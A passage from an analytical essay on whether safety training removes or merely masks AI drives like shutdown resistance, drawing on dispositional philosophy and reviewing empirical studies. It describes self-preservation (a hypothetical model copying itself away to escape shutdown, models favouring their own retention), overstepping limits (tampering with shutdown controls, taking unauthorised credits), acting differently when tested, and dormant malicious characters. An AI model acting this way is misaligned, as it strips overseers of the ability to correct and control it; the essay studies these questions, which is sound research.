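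Omohundro defined drives in two slightly different ways. In 2007 he called them tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which suggests that counteracting a drive removes it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes them as tendencies "which will be acted upon unless something explicitly contradicts them". On that wording, a drive could still exist when the system doesn't act on it, as with a masked disposition. He probably didn't intend a contrast, but a developer who has counteracted a drive would like to know whether it is gone or only masked.

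### Four ways to make a model comply

The systems in question are mostly large language models, networks that first learn to predict text. Developers then adjust a network's *parameters*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so that it behaves as they want. Safety training is the part of this process that aims to stop unwanted behaviour. In one common method, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers train the first model to produce more outputs of the preferred kind. This training rewards outputs without specifying how the network should produce them, so quite different internal changes can earn the same reward.

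Suppose a developer trains a model on software projects that take several days and rewards only finished work. The model comes to resist shutdown. When an operator announces a shutdown in the middle of a project, the model copies itself to another machine and carries on. The developer then trains it on thousands of shutdown notices until it complies in every test. The notice is the stimulus and the resistance is the manifestation. Inside the network, at least four things could have happened:

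- The mechanism behind the resistance is gone. Nothing in the model would join with a notice to produce resistance.
- The mechanism is still there, but another part of the network blocks its output. A notice still sets off a plan to resist, but the plan has no effect on what the model does.
- The mechanism is active while the model works, and perhaps makes it guard its files against interruption, but a notice switches it off.
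- There never was a drive. The model had learned from stories in which AIs resist shutdown, and it was imitating a character from them. Now it imitates a more obliging character.

Blocking the output would be an internal mask, and switching the mechanism off would be an internal fink. Imitation is harder to classify. Lewis said that a styrofoam dish near the Hater is disposed to end up broken, although it isn't fragile. In the same way, the imitating model was disposed to resist, but its resistance did not come from any goal that a shutdown would frustrate. Imitation can still be harmful, since a model that copies itself to another machine has done so whatever the reason.

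Something like this imitation seems to occur. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a test on Claude Opus 4, a model from their company, Anthropic. They wrote the start of a private thought about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed it by saying the goal was to make paperclips. They found it extremely implausible that the model's later training had encouraged this goal. Paperclips are a stock example in discussions of AI takeover, so the model had probably picked a goal that an AI with a secret goal would have in a story.

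### What each theory implies

Lewis, Choi, Clarke and the others developed their views for things like glasses, wires and people. The discussion below applies those views to AI, and none of its claims about AI are theirs.

On the simple conditional analysis, the retrained model has no drive to resist, whatever goes on inside the network, because it would not resist if a notice came.

On Lewis's reformed analysis, whether a trained model still has the drive depends on whether it switches the mechanism off or blocks the mechanism's output. A model that switches the mechanism off has an internal fink, like the enchanted glass. It still has the drive, because it would resist if a notice came and the mechanism stayed active. A model that blocks the output has an internal mask, like the glass with a scaffold inside it, and so lacks the drive. This result is awkward for anyone worried about safety,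 since either model could start resisting again if its switch or block failed.

Schlosser's version does a little better, since his independence condition lets him say that the blocked model has a drive if the notice itself triggers the block. If the block is always in place, his version has the same problem as with the packed cup.

Choi holds, as do Handfield and Bird, that a thing's own make-up can't mask or fink its dispositions, so on their view the retrained model has no drive. Clarke and Ashwell think it sometimes can, so on their view both the blocked model and the one that switches off could still have a drive. They don't have to say that there is a drive behind every internal process that prevents resistance, just as they don't have to say that Jim is lactose intolerant.

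On the proportion analysis, whether the model has the drive depends on how often it resists across many cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 shutdown notices that differ in wording, language and task, including many that the developer never tried. The model would have resisted 6,000 of them before safety training and would resist 20 now. It no longer has the drive if that requires resisting in half of the cases, but it still has it if one case in a thousand is enough. A low standard is reasonable for dangerous behaviour. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, note that for some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, even one situation in which a model does it may be cause for concern. But the proportion doesn't show why the model resists. In the 20 cases, a block might fail, or an unusual prompt might lead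 the model to imitate a rebellious character.

On Vetter's view, whether a model has the drive depends on how possible it is for the model to resist. A model with a blocked mechanism can resist, because the block might fail. A model whose mechanism is gone could also resist if someone retrained it, much as a steel cup can break in a strong enough press. So the two models differ only in degree, and measuring that degree again requires deciding which cases to include and how much weight to give them.

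Someone who believes in capacities would ask whether the mechanism still contributes anything. A language model gives a score to each possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. To simplify, suppose it has only two possible replies to a notice, one that resists, with score *r*, and one that complies, with score *c*. On the usual formula:

$$P(\text{resist})=\frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{c}}$$

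Before safety training, *r* is 3 and *c* is 0, so the model resists about 95% of the time. Suppose training leaves *r* at 3 and raises *c* to 15. The chance of resistance falls to about 6 in a million. Another model, which never had the mechanism, might have an *r* of 0 and a *c* of 12, which would give it the same chance of resisting. But in the retrained model something still pushes towards resistance, just as the plate still pulls on the charged ball when the ball doesn't move. On this view only the retrained model has the drive, although both models respond alike to this notice.

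Contributions inside real networks don't always simply add. A block might instead multiply the mechanism's contribution by zero, which would make *r* 0 as well. The block would then be more like the ethanol that keeps methanol from doing its usual harm, and the model would have a capacity it couldn't exercise.

| Theory | Mechanism gone | Output blocked | Switched off by the notice | Only imitation |
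|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple conditional analysis | No drive | No drive | No drive | No drive |
| Lewis's reformed analysis | No drive | No drive | Drive | No drive |
| Choi; Handfield and Bird | No drive | No drive | No drive | No drive |
| Clarke; Ashwell | No drive | Possibly a drive | Possibly a drive | No drive |
| Proportion of cases | No drive | Drive if it resists in enough cases | Drive if it resists in enough cases | Drive if it resists in enough cases |
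| Possibility | Very low degree | Some degree | Some degree | Some degree |
| Capacities | No drive | Drive | Drive until the notice comes | No drive |

The last column assumes that the model now imitates the obliging character whenever it works. The proportion and possibility views still allow a drive in that case because they count responses regardless of their source. Someone who holds either view could add a condition like Lewis's for fragility, so that resistance counts only if it is produced in the right way.

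### What is the model?

So far "the model" has meant what the developer trained, but a commercial AI product has many parts. Whether a drive has been removed or only masked may depend on which parts we count, as with the uranium and its boron rods.

Harding and Sharadin explicitly identify a language model with the function at its centre, which takes a list of *tokens* (words or parts of words) and gives a score to every token that could come next. This function depends only on the network's architecture and parameters. They count everything else as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone is checking whether a vase is a forgery. These conditions include the software that turns the user's text into tokens and uses the scores to pick the next one, as well as the hidden instructions and the input and output filters that companies often add. Harding and Sharadin regard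 this choice as largely a matter of convention, but it fits the practice of researchers, who vary the prompts and still take themselves to be testing the same model.

Under this convention, a filter is outside the model. Suppose a perfect filter blocks every output a model would use to resist shutdown. An exact duplicate of the model without the filter would resist, so the filter is an extrinsic mask, like the packing around a cup. Harding and Sharadin reach the same conclusion about harmful abilities. They argue that a model behind a perfect filter keeps its general ability, and that only the model and filter together lack it. They describe the ability as "masked" and compare the case to a vase in bubble wrap.

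Safety training is different because it changes the parameters. Harding and Sharadin hold that this produces a new model, even if the company keeps the old name. We therefore can't argue that the retrained model has the drive because the original did. The original isn't a duplicate of the retrained model, and every real duplicate also complies. Toughening a glass is a similar change, and nobody calls a toughened glass fragile just because it used to be. If safety training masks a drive, the mask is part of the model, and Choi and Clarke disagree about whether a mask can be part of the thing that has the disposition.

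Some engineering choices make the mask easier to separate from the rest of the model. Developers sometimes store the results of extra training in a small additional set of parameters that they can detach, much as a technician could detach the modulator from Tugby's robot. If they stored the safety training this way and the model resisted shutdown without it, Tugby would have a good case for saying that the drive was there all along. Usually, though, the training makes small changes throughout the network, so there is no separate part to remove.

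Identifying the model with a function also changes what Lewis's analysis implies. The parameters normally stay fixed while people use a model, so a shutdown notice changes the pattern of activity in the running network but not the function. If the model is the function, it keeps all its intrinsic properties whatever the input, and supposing that it keeps the drive's causal basis adds nothing. The reformed analysis then implies, as the simple one does, that there is no drive. For the reformed analysis to imply a drive that switches off, the model must be the running system, whose state can change during a conversation. So the difference between an internal fink and an internal mask, which decided the matter for Lewis, depends partly on what we call the model.

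Harding and Sharadin also propose that, to the extent that something stays the same in every evaluation of a model, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. This rule seems sensible for organising tests of ability, which is its intended purpose, but it would be a strange way to settle whether a drive exists. If all laboratories began testing their models only with filters on, the filters would count as parts of the models under this rule. A filter that had masked a drive from outside would become an internal mask, and Choi would presumably say that the drive no longer existed, although nobody had changed the networks.

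The bearer could also be something larger than the function. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses *language agents*, which combine a language model with files that record beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary sentences. In one simulated town, an agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. On a common dispositional theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have desires according to such theories.

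A drive in an agent of this kind might depend on a single sentence in its file. Suppose the file says that the agent must finish its project whatever happens, but the agent's language model, after safety training, disregards that sentence when a notice comes. If the drive belongs to the whole agent, the model may be masking a drive that the file supplies. If it belongs to the language model, the file is only a background condition. Deleting the sentence might remove the drive without any further training.

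### Being able to resist

Harding and Sharadin were writing about abilities, and it would be easy to take their conclusions as being about drives. They start from the idea that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Slightly simplified, their analysis is:

A model is able to do *X* if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably does *X* whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at *X*.

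They call the last condition "trying" for convenience and don't claim that the model has a will. To test for it, researchers can change the input in ways that should matter to the task and in ways that shouldn't. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, it should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, but the same answer when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model that answers 57 because the user told it to always say 57 will fail the test, so its answer isn't evidence that it can add.

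The same method could help distinguish a drive from imitation. If the original model resisted in order to finish its project, it should have stopped resisting once the project was complete but kept resisting when the notice was reworded. If it resisted mainly when the notice read like a scene from a film, imitation would be the better explanation. Harding and Sharadin warn that behaviour will never completely settle such questions, and that researchers may have to look inside the network.

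They argue that training on human preferences usually leaves a model's abilities intact. It changes the parameters relatively little, the usual methods penalise large departures from the original model's behaviour, further training easily undoes it, and suitable prompts get around it. Training instead changes how often the model tries to use those abilities. For example, a model that could produce hate speech before training would still succeed if it tried afterwards, but it tries far less often.

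This is plausible, but evidence that an ability survives training doesn't show that a drive does. A model that has stopped resisting shutdown may still know how to copy itself to another machine, just as a retired burglar may still know how to pick locks. Whether it has a *drive* to resist depends on whether it is disposed to try, and the training changed whether it tries.

Harding and Sharadin see a difficulty for their own account in a model trained so well that no prompt could make it try to produce hate speech. They want to say that the model has lost the ability, but it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest a possible amendment, which Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues had proposed for human abilities. Under this amendment, a model has an ability only if some action that would lead to success if tried is practically available to it. They count an action as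 available to a language model only to the extent that the model is likely to perform it.

If no input could make a perfectly trained model try to resist, the simple and proportion analyses imply that it has no drive to resist. Clarke, Ashwell or a believer in capacities could disagree, but they would have to identify something in the network that still favours resistance.

### The Assistant and what may lie behind it

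Even if we know which network we mean, a drive might belong to the network or to a character it portrays. According to the persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting what people write requires some grasp of what they want and believe. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute goals and preferences to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel, even if it is risky to attribute them to the network.

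They describe a range of views about whether anything besides the Assistant has aims:

- On the "operating system" view, the network only runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it.
- On the "router" view, training may also produce a simple mechanism that picks which character to play. If it picks whichever one keeps users talking, the system as a whole pursues their attention even if none of the characters cares about it.
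- On the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien aims of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them.

Other views fall between these. A second human-like character might be playing the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet, or the network might be simulating a whole story in which the Assistant later turns bad.

These views differ on what safety training could achieve. On the operating system view, if the training makes the Assistant a character who doesn't mind being switched off, then the Assistant has no drive to resist, and there is no other agent behind it that could have one. The network can still portray a character who would resist, but it can do so without having the drive itself, as a novelist can. On the shoggoth view, the training might change only the role, and a drive in the network could survive behind it.

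One of their examples closely resembles the difference between a mask and a fink. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a version of Alice who lies about the Olympics. Or it could play Alice but switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob wouldn't be lying, because he doesn't know about them.

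A model that complies with shutdown might be playing a character who wants to carry on but hides it, which would be a mask. Or it might play a determined character during the project and switch to an easy-going one when a shutdown notice arrives. The determined character would still resist a notice, but she never receives one because the model has switched characters by then. If the drive to carry on belongs to her, it is as strong as ever, but if it belongs to the network, the notice turns it off.

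Marks and colleagues also suggest how training might produce a mask by accident. They predict that training a model to deny knowing something it does know will make the Assistant a character who is more willing to lie. Similarly, if a model is trained not to claim that it deserves moral consideration, the network might infer that the Assistant believes it does and is hiding this. By the same reasoning, training a model to say that it doesn't mind shutdown could produce a character who minds and keeps quiet. They recommend adding training material that shows AIs comfortable with being turned off or modified, so that the network has such a character to draw on.

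It is unclear how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and the evidence is mixed. Outside the usual chat format, trained models mostly continue a text as an untrained one would, which counts against a strong shoggoth view. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a *user's* message about a coin flip, it strongly favoured the result that would give the Assistant a task it prefers. The network it was built from usually showed no such preference. This counts against treating a trained model as a pure predictor, although it could also mean that the Assistant's traits affect other text the model writes.

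Marks and colleagues expect that much longer training of the later kind would give aims more opportunity to develop outside any character. Networks have learned to play chess from rewards alone, without human games to imitate, so any goal-directedness they have can't come from a character. The developer's imaginary model learned to resist shutdown somewhat similarly, while earning rewards for finished projects. If the rewards produced the resistance directly, giving the Assistant a more obliging character might not affect it.

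## What evidence separates a masked drive from an absent one?

Suppose a researcher takes the developer's model, which now complies with every shutdown notice, and trains it a little more, and it starts to resist again. Safety training may have only masked the drive, and her training may have removed the mask. But her training may instead have given the model a new drive. It would then have acted like Martin's electro-fink on the dead wire, and the model she started with would have had only a finkish lack of the drive.

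Doctors have a similar problem with patch tests for skin allergies. They tape a little of a suspect substance to the patient's back and look for a rash, but occasionally the patch itself causes the allergy. Timing helps to tell the two cases apart, because someone who was already allergic usually reacts within a few days, while a new allergy tends to take more than a week to appear.

### Having a drive and being ready to acquire one

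Wet clay doesn't shatter when dropped, but it would if someone had fired it in a kiln first. It is disposed to *become* fragile, but it isn't fragile now. A glass cup in packing material is already fragile, and unpacking it doesn't change the glass, whereas firing gives the clay a new structure.

Let *T* be the researcher's extra training, *S* the arrival of a shutdown notice and *R* the model's resistance. These two conditionals are easy to confuse:

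$$S > R \qquad\qquad T > (S > R)$$

The first means that the model would resist if a notice came. The second means that if the researcher trained the model further, it would become one that would resist. Her experiment establishes only the second. That conditional is true of a model with a masked drive, but it is also true of many models with no drive at all, since enough training could presumably make almost any capable model resist. (Strictly, the stimulus for the drive is the notice, so the model has a finkish lack only if we count the training as part of the test.)

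We want to know whether her training supplied the causal basis of the resistance or only removed something that was blocking it. It could also have supplied only a missing part of that basis. Lewis imagined a glass that needs two properties to break and has only one of them. Similarly, safety training might have deleted one component of the mechanism behind the resistance and left the rest. The model would then lack the drive, but a little training could restore it. A developer might find this almost as worrying as a masked drive.

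### Counting the examples

In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and then learned them again. Relearning took him less time, so something had remained even though he couldn't recall the lists. The researcher can similarly train her model to resist shutdown again, alongside a control model that had the same safety training but never resisted shutdown, and count how many examples each needs before it resists half of the shutdown notices.

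Suppose, with invented numbers, that the former resister needs 40 examples and the control needs 900. The saving is:

$$\frac{900-40}{900}\approx 96\%$$

So something about resistance seems to have survived, but it needn't be a drive. The former resister might just learn faster in general, which the researcher can check by teaching both models an unrelated habit, such as ending each message with a proverb. It might also have kept the know-how for resisting without the drive. She can check this with another model that learned to copy itself to other machines when asked but never resisted a shutdown.

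| Model before the same safety training | Examples until it resists half of the notices | Examples until it learns the unrelated habit |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted shutdown | 40 | 300 |
| Never resisted | 900 | 310 |
| Never resisted, but knew how to copy itself | 60 | 305 |

The models learn the unrelated habit at nearly the same rate, so general learning speed doesn't explain the difference. Know-how explains most of it, because the model that could already copy itself needs 60 examples instead of 900, and the former resister needs 40. If the model with the know-how had needed 700, know-how would explain only a small part of the difference, and a surviving drive would be a much better explanation.

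How much a quick return should change her mind depends on how likely it would be without a masked drive:

$$\frac{P(\text{masked}\mid E)}{P(\text{absent}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{masked})}{P(\text{absent})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{masked})}{P(E\mid\text{absent})}$$

Here *E* is what she observes. Suppose she starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely. Suppose also that a quick return has a 90% chance with a masked drive and a 60% chance without one, because know-how often survives. Seeing a quick return then raises her confidence in a masked drive only from 50% to 60%. Suppose instead she finds that the former resister relearned far faster than both comparison models. If this has a 60% chance with a masked drive and a 10% chance without one, her confidence rises from 50% to about 86%.

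Which behaviors come back also matters. Suppose her new examples show only one kind of resistance, such as ignoring a notice. If the former resister also starts guarding its files the way it used to, and the control doesn't, she can't have taught it that through the examples alone. A slow return is hard to interpret, because a well-made mask might also be difficult to train away.

### Suppressing and restoring behaviour

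Few experiments on suppressed behaviour have studied convergent drives. Three recent studies deal instead with malicious answers, models' claims to have minds, and political slant, but their results raise the same problem of interpretation.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, a model from their company, OpenAI, on 6,000 programming requests with insecure answers. The model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*, and its misalignment score on 44 test questions was 17.7%. They then trained it on secure code, and after 120 examples the score was 0.1%. (Their summary table gives the number of examples as 200.) Training it instead on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, reduced the score to 0.5%.

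Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o behave badly, and 120 later examples stopped it. That difference in number doesn't show that the bad behaviour was masked rather than removed. GPT-4o may have needed far fewer than 6,000 examples to pick up the bad behaviour. It had also learned to behave well before it was trained on the insecure code, so the 120 examples may have had the advantage of relearning. Or, to return to the privileging problem, the insecure code may have masked GPT-4o's good behaviour, and the later examples may have removed the mask.

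The misbehaviour that remained after retraining is more informative. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps of training. The model retrained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject may mainly suppress the wider misbehaviour, while training on the original subject does more to reverse it. That is plausible, but writing insecure code could also be a separate habit that retraining on health advice did not affect. A more direct test would be to train the corrected model and a fresh GPT-4o on the same insecure code and count how many examples each needs before the wider misbehaviour appears.

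In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate what safety training suppresses by changing the activity inside three small models without retraining them. They asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, how much of a mind they and other things have. The models rated themselves 2.17 on average, 4.77 when the researchers counteracted the internal effect of safety training, and 7.04 when the researchers instead pushed them towards agreeing that they were conscious. The researchers set aside whether the models are conscious.

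If safety training was masking something, 4.77 is the better estimate of it, because the push probably created some of the rest. The push also raised the models' ratings for technological objects from 1.88 to 6.82, while 500 people gave an average of 1.86. The models learned from human writing, so it would be surprising if they had all along attributed so much more mind to machines than people do. But even the milder change raised the rating for technology to 3.66, about twice the human figure, so it may have added something too.

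Kim and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The models did as well as before on reasoning tests, so the changes probably hadn't caused general damage. Their ratings for humans hardly moved, which suggests they weren't just agreeing with everything. But the comparison only simulates a model without safety training. A model that had never received the training might have rated itself quite differently, so we can't tell from these results how much of the increase came from something the training had been masking.

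### Is there a drive to mask?

It is unclear whether current models have a drive to avoid shutdown that training could mask. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that could make an AI system hard to control. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", by which they mean that there is some evidence for it but the evidence has serious weaknesses, not that it is unlikely. None of the 19 studies met their standard for a stronger judgement that a property was present. They considered models only up to mid-2025, and later models may differ.

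In one of the best-known shutdown experiments, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told models partway through a list of maths problems that they were about to be shut down. Some of the most capable models usually avoided the shutdown and carried on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this unsurprising because the models had been told to finish the problems and had no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt them. He reports that when Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda repeated the test with clearer instructions on three leading models, the resistance disappeared.

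That result has two possible explanations. The models may have had no drive to avoid shutdown and misunderstood which instruction took priority, or they may have had the drive and the clearer instruction masked it. Another of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results favours the first explanation. According to Thorstad, the resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had been trying to preserve themselves, this should have given them a stronger reason to resist.

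*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a more careful test, which used ordinary office tasks instead of dramatic threats. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one, the model had to finish analyses before a virtual machine shut down, and it could gain time by tampering with the shutdown controls. In another, it had to keep a service running despite a budget shortfall, and it could take credits from another team without permission. The researchers ran seven tasks in eight variants on ten models, three times each. The models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

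In the basic version of the experiment, the models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the approved procedure, this rose to 37 of 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. In two other variants, the rules allowed the shortcut, and the models took it 7.6 points less often when it didn't help with the task than when it did. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference.

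This is good evidence that the models took shortcuts because the shortcuts were useful, rather than at random. It is much weaker evidence of a drive to survive or gain resources, because a strong habit of finishing tasks would explain the same results, and would also explain why the models usually tried the approved procedure first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use their label for the behaviour without claiming to know its cause. Ignorance of the rules explains some cases at most, because in 69 of the 83 shortcuts the researchers confirmed on review, the model had opened a document stating the relevant rules or limits before it acted.

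Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. When GPT-5.5 found the approved procedure blocked in the budget task, it reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Its developer would want this behaviour, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 lacks the tendency to take the shortcut or has a masked one. 168 clean runs don't even rule out that a model occasionally takes the shortcut. If the runs were independent, a model that took it 1.8% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never taking it in 168 runs.

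### Catching a model in an inconsistency

A model that has learned to deny wanting to survive may still act as if it wants to, like Ryle's skater who insists that the ice is safe but stays at the edge. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of mismatch. They gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace its AI system with one that did slightly better on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system in the first role but replacing it in the second.

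A model that decided based only on performance would almost never do this. Thirteen of the 23 models did it in more than 40% of the scenarios, and rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Models often raised the drawbacks of switching when they were in the first role but dismissed them in the second.

Role-play could produce the same pattern, because an actor also argues for whichever part he plays. To check this, Migliarini and colleagues asked the models to judge the same scenarios from an outsider's position. If the models were just playing both parts, their answers in both roles should have differed from the outsider's. In the models with the highest rates, the replacement's answers mostly agreed with the outsider's, and the existing system's often did not. So most of the inconsistency came from the role that faced removal. But a model could have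 learned from stories how a threatened AI talks, so this doesn't rule out imitation.

A low rate is also ambiguous. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it was the system in use and gave it published test results, it accepted replacement by nearly every rival, including some with lower scores. It may have learned to defer to any challenger, which would produce a low rate whether or not it also had a tendency to preserve itself. Migliarini and colleagues warn developers not to train models to do well on their test, because this would mask the behaviour, hiding it without changing its cause.

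### When a model notices the test

Someone who would run from a real fire may stroll out of the building during a fire drill. She still has the disposition to run from fires, and nothing is masking it, but she knows there isn't a fire. Similarly, a model that recognises a test may comply because it knows the shutdown isn't real. Lewis treats poisons in the same way, correcting the description of the stimulus and leaving the disposition unchanged.

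But test awareness could also work as a fink, by switching off whatever would produce resistance, or as a mask, if the model still favours resisting but holds back because someone is watching. Leftover effects, such as a plan to resist that the model makes and then drops, might distinguish a mask from the other two possibilities. A model that thinks the shutdown is pretend has no reason to make such a plan.

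Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their 1,680 transcripts and found 11 (less than 1%) in which a model clearly suspected a test. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." If that was its reason for complying, it might not have complied without the suspicion. In another, the same model thought it might be in a test and took the shortcut anyway. A model can suspect a test without writing it down, so the true number could be higher.

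Migliarini and colleagues added the sentence "This is an evaluation" to the instructions for two versions of the same model. In the version that reasons at length before answering, the rate of inconsistent answers fell by 13.5 points, from 33.2% to 19.7%. In the version that answers directly, it rose slightly, from 76.6% to 78.7%. We would expect this pattern if the reasoning version worked out what the test was for and adjusted its answers. But its rate without the added sentence varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points, so some or all of the fall may be chance. The sentence might also have prompted the model to compare the figures more carefully.

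Researchers disagree about how well models understand their own situation. Uuk and colleagues rated "situational awareness" as weakly implausible for models up to mid-2025, partly because it is hard to tell whether a model knows something about itself or has memorised it. This rating, they say, depends more than their others on how strictly the studies are scored. But a bad tendency can stay hidden in a test even if the model doesn't understand that it is being tested. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained models to have a malicious character that stayed dormant under ordinary inputs.

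A model's awareness that a scenario isn't real can also make it seem to have a drive it lacks. If it takes a shutdown test for a story about a rogue AI, it may resist only to play its part, and might accept a real shutdown.

### What a look inside the network adds

If a block always works, a model with a masked drive and a model with no drive will behave the same in every test. Researchers who can examine the network may still tell them apart, since only the model with the masked drive has a mechanism that favours resistance. But finding that a network still represents something does not show that it has a causal basis for acting on it.

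For example, Tam (2026) studied political slant in *The Neutral Mask* by comparing two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained only to predict text and one also trained on human feedback. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences on subjects ranging from abortion to cooking a steak. The first version often continued the political sentences in a partisan voice, while the second always gave a balanced answer.

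Tam used a *probe*, a simple statistical tool trained to extract one piece of information from a network's internal activity. After training on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, the probe could use the second model's activity to rank a Republican and a Democratic tweet correctly about 93% of the time. The model that gives neutral answers can therefore still tell the parties apart, and Tam concludes that training left the partisan structure intact behind a "mask". The probe shows that the model has knowledge about partisanship, but a referee can tell two teams apart without favouring either, so we need more evidence to say that the model has a partisan leaning.

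Tam looked for that evidence by pushing the internal activity of both versions in partisan directions. The partisan score moved by exactly the same amount in both, but only the first version's text became partisan. The equal movement is little evidence of what survived training because, as Tam notes, adding a fixed amount in a given direction always changes the score by the same amount. The difference in the text is more informative. This activity helped to cause partisan writing in the first version but apparently not in the second, so Tam concludes that training cut the connection between the activity and the writing.

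If the connection really is cut, then at least on Lewis's analysis the surviving structure is not a causal basis for partisan answers, because it would no longer cause them. Someone who accepts intrinsic masks could say that the cut is the mask, but they would have to show that repairing it would restore the old leaning rather than add a new one. Tam cites earlier work in which a push along the full partisan direction did change the second version's stance, so the cut can't be complete. But a strong enough push might create a leaning that wasn't there. Tam also identified five components of the internal activity that carried recognisable political content. In the second version, all five were inactive on every one of the 84 prompts, which looks more like a mechanism that isn't running than one whose output is blocked.

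These results come from a single model. Tam also trained the probe only on the second version and cautions that the first version's scores therefore can't be read as a measure of its partisanship.

Wang and colleagues went further in testing causes. They separated GPT-4o's internal activity into many components and found one that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions largely stopped their malicious answers. The weakening result is more useful here because strengthening a component could create behaviour that the model had no tendency towards. Weakening a component can stop a behaviour only if the component was contributing to it or if the change disrupts the model in some other way. To guard against general disruption, the researchers limited how incoherent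 the answers could become.

They also found that the component can become more active before any misbehaviour appears. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, its activity had already increased, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score began to rise when the share of bad examples reached between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject. At 5%, the tendency may have been too weak to affect the answers, like a plate that pulls on a heavy ball with a force of one newton, so nothing need have been masking the misbehaviour.

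For the model that used to resist shutdown, the researcher could start with a copy from before its safety training, which still resists. She would look for internal activity that helps cause the resistance, and check that weakening this activity makes the model resist less. Then she would see what happens to the same activity in the safety-trained model when a shutdown notice arrives. If it stops, the notice may be switching the drive off. If it continues and the model complies anyway, something else may be blocking or outweighing the drive. She could then weaken only the suspected block. If the resistance came back, and the same change had no such effect on a model that never resisted, she would have a strong case that safety training had masked the drive.

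None of the studies above does this for resistance to shutdown, although Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues suggest looking for internal signs of instrumental behaviour in future work. If the old activity is missing altogether, the drive that depended on it is probably gone, but a search for the old mechanism would miss any new way of resisting that the model developed during safety training.

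## Which conditions are the right ones for judging a drive?

Whether researchers watch a model's behaviour or look inside its network, the result depends on what the model is doing when the shutdown notice arrives. A model has more reason to resist a notice on the third day of a software project than one that comes just after it has suggested a recipe. People have a rough idea of which blows are a fair test of whether a glass is fragile, and we can work out the right conditions for testing a convergent drive from the theory that predicts it.

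### What should set off a convergent drive

Since a convergent drive depends on a goal, a shutdown notice is only part of its stimulus. The full stimulus is a situation in which:

- the system has a goal that the shutdown would threaten;
- it recognises the threat;
- it expects that something it could do would help;
- it has the means to do it.

Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, gives much the same explanation for the resistance that researchers have provoked in adversarial tests. He attributes it to goal pursuit combined with tools and situational awareness, not to a survival instinct.

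It seems better not to add a fifth condition, that no other goal matters more. Thorstad points out that an agent may also care about what people prefer, so an act that serves one of its goals may not serve its goals taken together. But if we added the condition, a model that accepts shutdown out of respect for its operator would never have faced the right conditions, and almost any system with a goal would have the drive by definition. Without it, we can count respect for the operator as part of the model, and ask what a model with that respect does when the other four conditions hold.

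The four conditions also don't imply that any particular model has the drive. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to a well-known mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. That argument concerns what would happen under most ways of rearranging an agent's values, so we can infer little from it about how an agent with one particular set of values will behave.

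### Calm models and models under orders

If one of the four conditions is missing, a calm response is weak evidence that the drive is absent. A model with no unfinished work loses nothing by stopping. One that reads the notice as a routine log entry doesn't see a threat, and one that expects another copy to finish the project has no reason to resist. A model in a chat window may have no way to reach another machine.

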